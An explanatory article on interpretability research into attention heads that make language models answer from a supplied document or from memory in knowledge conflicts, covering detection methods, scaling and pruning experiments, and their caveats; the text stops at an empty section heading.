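# Pruning, scaling and reweighting attention heads to make language models follow their documents

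## What does it mean to follow a document, and what does an attention head do?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. After training on large collections of text, many facts can be recovered from its weights, so it can usually name the capital of Poland without looking it up. People also give models documents along with their questions, such as a retrieved web page, a contract or a news report. The document usually agrees with what the model learned in training, but when they conflict, the answer may come from either. One line of research tries to control which source the model uses by adjusting a few of its internal parts, called attention heads, while it runs.

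*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) uses a nearly minimal example of the disagreement, the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". A model can answer "London", which is in the prompt, or "Warsaw", which it learned in training. Neither answer is clearly wrong, because the prompt doesn't specify whether the first sentence is a premise to accept or an error to ignore.

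A model's parametric memory is what it learned in training and can recall without a document. The name comes from the parameters, or weights, that store it. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, distinguished this memory from the knowledge in a supplied passage and used the term knowledge conflict for cases where the two contradict each other. Context faithfulness means answering according to the supplied text even where it contradicts parametric memory. A faithful answer can still be false, as when a model follows its passage and answers "London" to the question about Poland.

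If a document says that Poland's capital is London, a model's answer can show whether it prefers the document or its memory only if it had already learned that the capital is Warsaw. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, therefore first asked the model each question without a document and kept only the questions it answered correctly.

There is also a third outcome, in which the model gives neither answer. Yu and colleagues print a case where the model names Antigua and Barbuda as the capital of Antigua and Barbuda. Longpre and colleagues count such answers separately, but their summary measure, the memorization ratio, leaves them out:

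$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the model gives the original, memorized answer, and $p_s$ is the share in which it gives the substituted one. If a change to the model turned half of each kind of answer into nonsense, the ratio would not change. The scoring method can also hide such answers. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses two methods. The first lets the model write up to ten tokens and searches the text for either city, and the second compares the probabilities of the two cities. The second method always picks one of the two cities, so it cannot detect a third answer.

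### Two kinds of conflict

Most experiments create conflicts by substitution. Longpre and colleagues start with a question, its answer and a passage containing the answer, then replace every occurrence of the answer in the passage with another name. One of their questions asks whom the United States fought in the First World War, and in the altered passage the country declares war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. The replacement is usually of the same type as the original, such as a place for a place or a person for a person. The method takes little effort and scales well, but it makes the text somewhat less natural. Human graders judged 84% of passages with same-type swaps grammatical, compared with 98% of unaltered passages. Work on attention heads uses "substitution conflict" in a narrower sense, for a swap made in one short statement, as in the Poland prompt.

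In a coherent conflict, the document is a fluent paragraph that supports the altered answer. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) gives an example that names Beijing as the capital of France, praises the city's culture and landmarks, and presents it as the centre of French politics, arts and commerce. Li, Chen and Tong had a language model write each paragraph's template and checked it by hand. The passages are about 120 tokens long.

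The two forms differ in more than coherence. The Beijing paragraph names Beijing three times, while the short statement names it once. The paragraph also ends with an explicit question and the start of an answer, whereas the short version used by Li and colleagues repeats the opening of the false sentence and leaves the model to finish it. Any of these differences could explain why a model behaves differently in the two kinds of conflict.

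Knowledge conflicts can also arise when documents contradict one another, or when a model's memory yields different answers to two wordings of the same question. But the work on attention heads deals almost entirely with conflicts between a document and the model's memory.

### When the document should win

Facts can change after a model's training ends. Fouilhé and colleagues use the football World Cup as an example. Argentina's men were world champions from 2022 until the 2026 final, when Spain beat them. A model trained before that match has the old champions in memory, and a user who supplies the result wants the model to use it. Much of the practical interest comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system fetches passages for the model to answer from. The passages are of little use if the model answers from memory instead.

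But the supplied text may be false. It may also have been planted to steer the model's output, as in a prompt injection, or be irrelevant, because search systems often return passages that do not bear on the question. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for controlling how models use context, divides contexts into gold (relevant and in line with the correct answer), conflicting (relevant but contrary to the model's memory) and irrelevant. A model scores 1 on gold and conflicting contexts if it gives the answer the context supports, and 1 on irrelevant contexts if it gives the same answer it gave with no context.

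That rule is workable, but it fixes by definition something users would want to decide case by case. It rewards a model for accepting "London", and for keeping a wrong memory when the passage is irrelevant. Li and colleagues hold that there is no absolute "correct" behaviour here and leave the choice of source to the user and the application. This seems right, at least for the short prompts. A false sentence about Poland and a true sentence about the World Cup can have the same form, and a model whose training ended before the final has no stored fact to tell them apart. A method that makes a model follow its documents more closely will also make it follow bad documents more closely, unless something else filters those out first.

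### The test sets

Seven test sets recur in the experiments, and they differ mainly in how artificial their text is. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) introduces DRUID because template-based sets such as CounterFact leave out retrieval and therefore lack the long, hedged and partly relevant passages that a search engine returns.

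| Test set | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| World Capital | The Poland prompt with other names: 62,992 prompts that match 248 countries with the capitals of other countries |
| CounterFact | A short false statement about a product, person or place, then an unfinished sentence calling for the same fact |
| ParaConflict | Questions on capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, company founders and company headquarters, each with no conflict, a substitution conflict or a coherent conflict; the set comes from Li and colleagues |
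| Natural Questions | Questions from real people, with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer |
| NQ-Swap | Natural Questions passages in which another name replaces the answer, after the method of Longpre and colleagues |
| MemoTrap | Instructions that run against a familiar wording, such as ending "Better late than" with the word "early" |
| DRUID | 5,490 pairs of a fact-checked claim and a piece of evidence, mostly retrieved from the web, with human labels for relevance and for whether the evidence supports the claim |

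### Inside a transformer

The models in these experiments are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector at a position; it adds to it. Jin and colleagues write the step for position $i$ and layer $\ell$ as

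$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and $m$ that of its feed-forward block. The vector at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only through what they add to it and read from it.

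An attention head moves information between positions. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lays it out, a head reads from the current and earlier positions, selects which of them to attend to, gathers information there and writes the result to the current position. The selection works by matching. At the current position $i$ the head multiplies the stream by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query vector $q_i$, and at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ it multiplies the stream by another matrix $W_K$ to get a key vector $k_j$. The better a key matches the query, the larger the attention weight:

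$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1 over the positions $j$, and $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Two more matrices govern what the head passes on. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts a vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each position, the head averages these vectors using the attention weights, and the output matrix $W_O$ converts the average into a vector that the layer can add to the stream:

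$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues stress that the queries and keys, which determine where a head reads, are separable from the values and outputs, which determine what it does with the information there.

At the last position of the Poland prompt, just after "A:", the model has to produce a city. If one head puts most of its weight on the token "London", and its value and output matrices preserve that token's identity, the head adds something to the stream that makes "London" more likely. Another head that attends to "Poland" can make "Warsaw" more likely, even though "Warsaw" appears nowhere in the prompt, because the head copies from the stream at the "Poland" position, where earlier layers have already added information about Poland.

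Some of that material comes from the feed-forward blocks. A feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Jin and colleagues adopt the view from earlier work that such blocks can act as a key-value memory for facts, in which a pattern in the stream (the key) triggers the addition of associated information (the value). If so, a head that raises "Warsaw" need not store the fact itself. It may only carry the fact to the position where the model uses it, in which case weakening the head would stop the fact from getting there but would not erase it.

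After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The result of each comparison is a logit, the token's score, and a final softmax turns all the logits into probabilities. For two competing tokens the relation is simple:

$$\frac{P(\text{London})}{P(\text{Warsaw})} = e^{\,\text{logit}(\text{London}) - \text{logit}(\text{Warsaw})}$$

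Only the gap between the two logits determines which answer wins. The final vector is a sum, so this gap splits into contributions from individual heads and feed-forward blocks, and researchers use this split to search for heads that favour one answer. The split is exact only if we ignore layer normalization, as Elhage and colleagues also do. Layer normalization rescales the stream before it enters a layer. In a real model, the size of the rescaling depends on the whole sum, so removing one head slightly changes how much everything else contributes.

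### Three places to intervene

A layer has many heads working in parallel. Software usually joins their results end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding up the outputs. For a layer with $H$ heads,

$$a_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{h} \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{h} W_V^{h} x_j$$

This is what makes it possible to treat heads as separate parts at all. Pythia-1.4b, an openly available model that Yu and colleagues studied closely, has 24 layers of 16 heads, 384 in all; GPT-2 XL has 1,200. The interventions alter this sum in three places, which a modified version of the formula shows together:

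$$\tilde a_i = \sum_{h \in K} \alpha_h \, W_O^{h} \sum_{j \le i} \tilde A_{ij}^{h} W_V^{h} x_j$$

Attention reweighting makes the innermost change, to the attention weights $\tilde A$. It raises or lowers how much a head attends to chosen tokens, such as those in the document, and does not change the head's value and output matrices. Setting a weight to zero stops the head from reading that token. Jin and colleagues do this to trace which parts of a prompt the last position draws on.

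The scaling factor $\alpha_h$ multiplies the head's output. At 1 the output is unchanged, at 0 the head contributes nothing, and at a negative value the layer subtracts what it would have added. Yu and colleagues apply the factor to the head's value vectors, which has the same effect as scaling the output because the remaining steps are weighted sums and a matrix multiplication.

Scaling and reweighting have different effects on a head that reads from both sources. Such a head might put a weight of 0.6 on "Poland", 0.3 on "London" and 0.1 on the rest. Scaling by 0.5 halves the head's contribution but keeps the mixture, so "Poland" still counts for twice as much as "London". Reweighting to 0.2 on "Poland" and 0.7 on "London" changes the mixture, and the weights still sum to 1.

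The outermost change is to $K$, the set of heads that the model keeps. Pruning a head, also known as ablation, means setting its output to zero while the model runs, which is equivalent to scaling that head by 0. Choosing which heads to prune is difficult because 384 heads give $2^{384}$ possible sets, too many to try. Researchers therefore rank the heads by some measure of their influence and prune from the top of the list.

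All three interventions leave the model's stored weights unchanged, and switching them off restores the original behaviour. While they are on, every later layer reads the altered stream, so its heads may attend to different tokens and its feed-forward blocks may add different material. The final gap between "London" and "Warsaw" can therefore change by more or less than the head's own contribution, or even in the opposite direction. For this reason, the names for heads are best understood as descriptions of measured effects. On the inputs tested, a memory head raises the memorized answer relative to the document's answer, and a context head does the reverse. Whether a head keeps its role on other inputs has to be tested.

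## How are heads that favour memory or context found?

An attention head that puts most of its weight on "London" in the Poland prompt need not make "London" a more likely answer, because its value and output matrices may turn the information from that token into something unrelated to either city. Attention weights show which tokens a head draws information from, but its effect on the answer has to be measured separately.

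A head can also have both a direct effect on the answer, which is what its own output adds to the logits, and an indirect effect, which comes from the changes that output causes in later heads and feed-forward blocks. Detection methods differ in which of these effects they measure, so two sound methods can rank the same head very differently.

### Projecting a head's output onto the two answers

Yu and colleagues use logit attribution. They take one head's share of the final vector and compare it with the stored vectors for the two cities, called unembedding vectors and written $u$:

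$$\Delta_h = (u_{\text{London}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}})^\top o_N^h$$

Here $N$ is the last position in the prompt and $o_N^h$ is the vector that head $h$ adds there. A positive $\Delta_h$ means the head pushes towards "London", and a negative $\Delta_h$ means it pushes towards "Warsaw". The model already computes every $o_N^h$ in an ordinary run, so one run is enough to score all the heads.

Yu and colleagues applied this projection to 200 prompts, 100 that the model had answered with the city in the prompt and 100 that it had answered from memory. The heads' roles varied from one batch of five prompts to the next, but some heads consistently favoured either memory or context. The researchers then scaled each of these heads up and down, counted how many answers changed, and kept the one memory head and the one context head with the strongest effect. In Pythia-1.4b, the memory head is head 7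 in layer 15. The paper places the context head in layer 19 but numbers it inconsistently.

The projection captures only a head's direct effect. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) describes three things it leaves out. The final layer normalization rescales every contribution, though this matters little when ranking heads within one prompt. Later heads may amplify, cancel or even reverse a head's effect. A head's output may also begin to favour an answer only after a later feed-forward block has transformed it, which no linear projection can detect. The second and third problems are worse for early heads, which have more layers after them.

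### Scoring heads by where they look

Much of the work on long documents uses a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which researchers hide a short sentence (the needle) in a long irrelevant text and ask a question that the sentence answers. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) used the test to define a copying score. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) states the rule precisely: a head copies the token at position $j$ if the model generates that same token while the head's largest attention weight is on position $j$. The score is the share of the needle that the head copies:

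$$\text{copy}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set of tokens the head copies. If the needle has five tokens and the head's largest weight is on the right token for three of them, the score is 0.6. Researchers average over many needles and call the top scorers retrieval heads.

This score can find only heads that might favour context. A head that carries "Warsaw" from the "Poland" position gets no credit for it, because "Warsaw" does not appear in the text. The score also counts only verbatim copying. When Gema and colleagues computed it on a test where the model must infer the answer from the needle's meaning, the best head's average fell from 0.97 to 0.03.

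Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, drop the copying requirement. Their score, QRScore, adds up the attention that flows from the tokens of the question $q$ to the tokens of the relevant documents $D^*$:

$$Q(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{d \in D^*} \sum_{s \in q} \sum_{t \in d} A_{st}^h$$

Zhang and colleagues average each head's score over a set of examples. The examples need labels showing which documents are relevant, but they don't need answers, and the model doesn't have to generate anything. Seventy examples from a test of chat assistants' long-term memory were enough. When the team disabled the top 32 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, about 3% of the total, the model failed the needle test almost completely. Disabling the 32 heads with the best copying scores did much less damage.

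That improvement comes partly from the formula and partly from using more natural data. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by using each set of heads to pick out relevant passages in the long-term memory test. In Qwen-2.5-7B, recall was 70.7% with heads chosen by copying score on needle data, 79.7% with heads chosen by the new score on the same data, and 83.2% with heads chosen by the new score on natural data.

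Disabling these heads showed that they causally affect the model's output, but attention to the right text does not guarantee the right answer. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on following a path through a list of connections between points. As the list grew, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. The query-focused heads still ranked the correct connection among the top 5% at most steps, although the absolute weight they gave it dropped sharply.

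### Combining where a head reads with what it writes

Gema and colleagues designed logit-contribution scoring, or LOCOS, for cases in which the token a head reads differs from the token it promotes. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write a vector that raises "Yuki", the name that answers the question. LOCOS breaks the head's direct contribution into one term for each position it reads from:

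$$\phi_j^h = A_{Nj}^h \; u_y^\top W_O^h W_V^h x_j$$

where $y$ is the correct answer token. A large attention weight counts for nothing if what the head writes from that position has no component in the direction of the answer. The method then compares the needle with the rest of the text:

$$S_h = \operatorname{mean}\left[\;\sum_{j \in n} \phi_j^h \;-\; \frac{|n|}{N-|n|} \sum_{j \notin n} \phi_j^h \;\right]$$

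Here $n$ is the set of needle positions, and the mean runs over the answer tokens in all trials that the model answered correctly. In an example from Gema and colleagues, a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text contributes 4.7 to the answer's logit. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, an average of 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the difference is 4.47. The subtraction cancels the contribution of heads that raise the answer's logit equally from every position, for example because the answer is a common word.

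To test the ranking, they disabled the top heads in six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. They replaced each head's query vector with a fixed average, which makes the head read roughly evenly from the whole text. This is milder than pruning because the head still produces some output. They then tested the models on NoLiMa, a needle test whose questions share few or no words with the needle, and scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1.

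Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with no heads disabled. Disabling five LOCOS heads lowered this to 0.321, while disabling the five best heads by copying score left it at 0.406. Disabling 50 heads lowered it to 0.000 for LOCOS and 0.292 for the copying score, and disabling random heads never lowered it below 0.358. With 50 LOCOS heads disabled, five of the six models fell to nearly zero, and Qwen3-32B fell to 0.077. The models recalled well-known facts and did simple arithmetic about as well as before, so the damage was largely specific to reading from the text.

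LOCOS selects heads that raise the correct answer's logit, so disabling them should lower that logit whether or not they retrieve anything. As a control, Gema and colleagues also disabled the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as raising the answer's logit mainly from outside the needle, and performance hardly changed. This control is weaker than it looks, because their derivation shows that a head that reads the needle and lowers the answer's logit also gets a negative score, and removing such a head should do no harm. Results on other tasks give some further support. Disabling the same 50 heads in Qwen3-8B cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a story.

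A second control still compared needle with background but used only attention weights. Disabling the 50 heads it ranked highest left Qwen3-8B with a score of 0.148 and Qwen3-32B with 0.346, so these heads were less important than the ones LOCOS found. The two methods were about equal on two other models. On Gemma-3-27B the attention-only version found more important heads, with the score falling to 0.118 when 20 were disabled, against 0.369 for LOCOS. Including what a head writes therefore made the ranking more reliable across models, though it didn't improve the ranking on all of them.

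LOCOS does not by itself separate memory heads from context heads, because its trials contain no knowledge conflict and its formula has no term for a memorized answer. Replacing $u_y$ with $u_{\text{London}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}}$ would add one and give Yu and colleagues' score broken down by position. LOCOS would still measure only direct effects, which favours late layers. In Qwen3-8B, its top-scoring groups of heads are in layers 29 to 34 of 36, whereas Ye and colleagues place the query-focused heads in layers 17 to 20. The middle heads may locate the passage and the later ones deliver the answer, but the score's bias towards late layers could also explain some of the difference.

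### Changing one head and running the model again

The most straightforward way to measure a head's effect is to disable it, run the model again and see how the answer's probability changes. Disabling a head can also change what later layers compute, so the result includes both direct and indirect effects. Jin and colleagues first zeroed the output of whole attention or feed-forward blocks over windows of five layers in GPT-2 XL. Feed-forward blocks mattered mostly in the early layers, while attention mattered most in the middle and late layers at the last position of the prompt, where they then looked for individual heads.

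Knocking out single heads can miss important ones. If two heads carry the same information, removing either one alone may change nothing. Li and colleagues found that a head can carry information from both memory and context, in which case its two effects can offset each other.

A knock-out can also mislead in the other direction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that removing most of the heads not responsible for learning from the prompt appeared to improve such learning, probably because the damaged model was worse at ordinary prediction, which left more for the prompt to contribute. Similarly, in a knowledge conflict, a knock-out could raise the share of "London" answers by generally damaging what the model knows about Poland.

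Activation patching works in the opposite direction, by restoring a head instead of removing it. Gema and colleagues run the model once with the needle and once with the needle removed or scrambled. They then insert one head's activation from the intact run into the damaged run and let all later layers respond. The score is the resulting increase in the logit gap between the correct answer $y$ and its strongest rival $r$:

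$$\text{CA}(h) = (\ell_y - \ell_r)_{\text{patched}} - (\ell_y - \ell_r)_{\text{damaged}}$$

In Qwen3-8B, the ten best heads by this measure were also mostly in the upper layers, but only two of them were among the LOCOS top ten.

Jin and colleagues use path patching, which holds the other heads still. For the context score the steps are:

1. Run the model on the Poland prompt and record every head's activation.
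2. Replace "London" with a placeholder for an unknown word, run the model again and record the activations.
3. Run the original prompt once more with every head fixed at its value from step 1, except the head under test, which gets its value from step 2.

The score is the change in the gap between the document's answer $a_c$ and the memorized answer $a_m$:

$$S_c^h = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(P(a_c) - P(a_m)\big) - \big(\tilde P_h(a_c) - \tilde P_h(a_m)\big)\Big]$$

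$P$ comes from the original run and $\tilde P_h$ from step 3. The table works through three heads with invented probabilities.

| Run | P(London) | P(Warsaw) | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | |
| Head A replaced | 0.40 | 0.48 | −0.08 | 0.28 |
| Head B replaced | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| Head C replaced | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Head A supports the document's answer and head B works against it, so someone who wanted the model to follow the document would prune heads like B first. The score can miss a head's effect, as it does with head C. Replacing head C lowers the probability of each city by 0.10 and raises that of other words, yet its score is zero.

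The memory score swaps the two answers in the formula and uses a different alteration. The placeholder replaces "Poland" in both the statement and the question, while "London" stays. A head that carries "Warsaw" from the "Poland" position then loses its source. Because the alterations differ, a head can score highly on both memory and context, so the memory score is not just the context score with its sign reversed.

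Jin and colleagues describe the score as a change in logits, but their formula uses probabilities, and the choice affects how heads rank. Suppose that replacing a head lowers the logit gap between "London" and "Warsaw" by 1, and that all other words have negligible probability. If each city starts with a probability of 0.5, the score is 0.46. If "London" starts at 0.99, the same change gives a score of only 0.03. The average score therefore depends mostly on prompts where the model is undecided.

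Path patching holds the other heads fixed, which stops them from compensating for the change or amplifying it. It does not fix the feed-forward blocks, so some indirect effects remain. When a head is pruned, however, all later heads respond to its missing output, so its path-patching score imperfectly predicts the effect of pruning it.

### Tracing the answer backwards

Running the model once per head is slow. A backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust a model's weights, can score every head together. Before turning to path patching, Jin and colleagues computed a gradient importance for each head:

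$$I^h = \mathbb{E}\left|\,(z^h)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z^h}\right|$$

Here $z^h$ is the head's output before the output matrix, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that falls as the target answer becomes more probable. The gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in the output on the loss, and multiplying it by the output estimates the effect of removing that output. Jin and colleagues computed the importance with the memorized answer as the target, then with the document's answer, and subtracted the second from the first to get a memory score.

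The estimate takes later layers into account, but it assumes that the effect of a tiny change scales up proportionally, which may not be true. The absolute value also discards direction, so a head that suppresses "Warsaw" can look as important as one that promotes it. As a check, Jin and colleagues took the top 5% of heads on each list, looked at which token each head's output favoured most, and found that the two groups favoured different answers. The researchers still replaced the method because they judged that the gradient for one head mixes in the influence of others.

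Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, use a more elaborate backward pass called AttnLRP. It starts with the logit of the chosen answer and distributes credit for it backwards through the layers, with special rules for steps such as layer normalization that make ordinary gradients noisy. Adding up a head's positive credit gives its relevance $R_h$. The researchers compare relevance in two settings:

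$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{open}}\big[R_h(y_{\text{doc}})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{closed}}\big[R_h(y_{\text{mem}})\big]$$

In the open-book setting, the model receives an altered document and gives the altered answer. In the closed-book setting, it has no document and answers correctly from memory. The 100 heads with the highest $D_h$ are labelled "in-context heads" and the 100 with the lowest are labelled "parametric heads". These labels come from comparing two settings, whereas a path-patching score compares two answers within one conflict. A head that matters equally in both settings scores near zero, and the method misses heads that work only by suppressing an answer because it discards negative credit.

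AttnLRP can also divide a head's credit among the parts of the prompt. For each token $j$, the researchers add up the positive credit given to every attention weight that reads from it:

$$\rho_j^h = \sum_i R^+\!\left(A_{ij}^h \mid y\right)$$

They then total this over the tokens of the question and, separately, over the tokens of the answer in the document. Heads with high totals on the question are "task heads", and those with high totals on the answer are retrieval heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, credit for the question peaked in the middle layers and credit for the answer in later ones. This split helps to explain why disabling in-context heads hurt the model even when it was given no document, since some of those heads were probably attending to the question.

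Kahardipraja and colleagues also compared their ranking with one based on attention. Disabling 20 of their in-context heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced correct answers about as much as disabling 100 heads from the attention-based ranking.

### Learning which heads to switch off

A score for each head says little about how heads behave in combination. Learned masks search for a whole set at once. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour material simply because it appeared in the prompt. Each head gets a gate:

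$$m_h = \mathbf{1}\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell_h + g}{\tau}\right) > \tfrac{1}{2}\right]$$

A gate of 1 leaves the head on and 0 switches it off. Training adjusts $\ell_h$ but not the model's own weights. The random noise $g$ varies whether heads are on or off during training, and $\tau$ controls how smooth $\sigma$ is. After training, the noise is removed and a head stays on if $\ell_h$ is positive. The training objective favours the answer the model gave without the context over the statements in the context, and penalises switching off many heads.

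*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) applies a similar search to prompts with a planted distractor. Its objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[M_{\text{masked}} - M\big] + \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_h \sigma(\alpha_h)$$

$M$ is the margin by which the correct answer beats the distractor, $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all heads, and a higher $\alpha_h$ makes switching off head $h$ more likely. The second term penalises each head removed, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers then ranked the heads by their mask scores and kept the top 80. They chose this number on held-out prompts to balance recovery from the distractor against harm to clean prompts.

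*Causal Head Gating* (2025) lets gates take any value between 0 and 1, and pushes them towards 0 or towards 1. A head facilitates the task if its gate stays high even when pushed towards 0, and interferes with the task if its gate stays low even when pushed towards 1.

A mask can find a pair of redundant heads that single knock-outs would miss, because it can switch off both at once. But several sets may satisfy the objective about equally well, and which one training finds can depend on the data, the noise and the size of the penalty. The mask also doesn't show what each head in the set does. The two entrainment searches look for heads whose removal weakens the prompt's influence. Finding heads to remove so that a model follows its documents would require the opposite objective.

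### The number of runs

One reason to combine methods is to reduce computation. Yu and colleagues, for example, scored all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b by projection and ran the scaling test only on the promising ones. The methods compare as follows for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads.

| Method | Computation for each prompt | Does it include effects through later layers? |
|---|---|---|
| Logit attribution | One forward run | No |
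| Copying score | Generating one answer | Measures attention only |
| Query-to-document attention | One forward run | Measures attention only |
| LOCOS | Generating one answer | No |
| Knocking out each head | 1,201 forward runs | Yes |
| Activation patching | 1,202 forward runs | Yes |
| Path patching | 1,202 forward runs for each score | Only through feed-forward blocks |
| Gradient importance | A forward and a backward pass for each of two answers | Yes, as a straight-line estimate |
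| AttnLRP relevance | A forward and a backward pass in each setting | Yes, by its rules for sharing credit |
| Learned mask | Repeated forward and backward passes during training | Yes |

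## What happens when one head is scaled up or down?

Yu and colleagues reported in 2023 that changing the output of a single attention head in Pythia-1.4b switched most answers from the memorized capital to the one in the prompt. This result started attempts to use attention heads to control whether a model answers from memory or from context.

They chose the scaling factors using the same 200 prompts they had used to find the heads. To select those prompts, they counted how often each country and city appears in the Pile, the 210 million documents that make up Pythia's training data. They then sorted the prompts into ten bins from rarest to most common and drew 20 from each, half of which the model had answered from memory. Scaling the memory head (head 7 in layer 15) by −0.7, which reverses its output and shrinks it by 30%, had the strongest effect. The model switched to the document's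 city on 86% of the 100 prompts it had answered from memory, and gave the memorized city on none of them. The same procedure picked out heads in other layers of Pythia-2.8b and GPT-2 XL.

They then applied this head and factor to all 62,992 prompts.

| Answer names | Original model | Memory head scaled by −0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The document's city | 26% | 86.2% |
| The memorized city | 43% | 4% |
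| Neither city | 31% | 9.8% |

The last row is what remains after the other two. (The paper's abstract puts the document's share at 88%.) The document's city gained 60 points, of which a net 21 or so came from answers that had named neither city. In 77% of those answers, the model had only repeated the country's name, as it did with Antigua and Barbuda. Yu and colleagues write that the intervention turned 83% of these repetitions into memorized answers. They must have meant document answers, because otherwise the repetitions alone would put the memorized share near 20%.

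The full set tests new pairs of names but not a new kind of question, because the tuning examples came from that set and every prompt in it asks for a capital in the same words.

The answers also changed form. Before the intervention, 7,961 answers (13%) began with "The capital of", the country's name and "is". Afterwards 57,440 did (91%), and 92% of those went on to name the document's city. The model was repeating the false sentence from the prompt almost word for word. Yu and colleagues suggest that scaling the head down makes the model attend more to the prompt and copy from it, but they did not test this. A model that has begun to repeat a sentence will usually finish it, so the head may have more effect on whether the model repeats the prompt than on which of two competing facts it gives. Having the model answer with only a city name would help separate these explanations.

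### From a scaling factor to an answer

Some invented numbers show what a factor of −0.7 can do to the choice between two cities. Call the logit of "Warsaw" minus the logit of "London" the lead of the memorized answer. Suppose the memory head adds 1.5 to this lead and everything else in the model subtracts 0.5. If we multiply the head's output by $\alpha$, then

$$\text{lead}(\alpha) = 1.5\,\alpha - 0.5, \qquad P(\text{Warsaw}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{lead}(\alpha)}}$$

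where the probability considers only these two cities.

| Factor | From the head | From everything else | Lead | P(Warsaw) | P(London) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| −0.7 | −1.05 | −0.5 | −1.55 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The lead of "Warsaw" falls to zero at a factor of one third, so pruning the head is enough to switch the answer if the model always picks the likelier word. Reversing the head makes a difference on prompts where the rest of the model also raises the memorised answer. If the rest of the model added 0.5 to the lead instead of subtracting it, pruning would leave "Warsaw" ahead by 0.5, while a factor of −0.7 would put "London" ahead by 0.55.

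This calculation changes one term in a sum and assumes the others stay the same. In a real model they don't, partly because layer normalization divides the final vector by a number that grows with the vector's length. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of single heads in several models, including some from the Pythia family. Removing a head that mattered tended to shorten the vector, and the smaller divisor then made the remaining contributions larger. They estimate very roughly that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on the correct word's logit. The effect matters less when comparing the logits of two cities, because the division rescales both by nearly the same factor, which changes the size of the difference but rarely its sign.

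Later layers can change the sign of the lead. Rushing and Nanda found neurons in feed-forward blocks that partly cancel what an earlier head has written, and cancel less once the head is gone. Suppose a later block always cancels 40% of what our memory head adds. In the original run the block contributes −0.6, so the rest of the model must contribute 0.1 to give the same lead of 1.0. Pruning the head also removes the cancellation, which leaves a lead of 0.1, so "Warsaw" is still more likely. When the head is scaled by −0.7, the lead is −0.53 instead of −1.55, and the probability of "Warsaw" is 0.37 instead of 0.18. Real compensation is less regular. For the same head, it varied greatly from one word to the next and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

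The calculation also covers only one position in the text. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 2023 paper and two related papers. They point out that the 2023 paper doesn't specify where the scaling applied, and they infer that it applied everywhere. If so, the head's altered output at "Poland" and "London" also reaches later layers, and the head acts again at each new word of the answer. That would fit the change in how the answers begin.

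### Why is it harder to restore the memorized answer?

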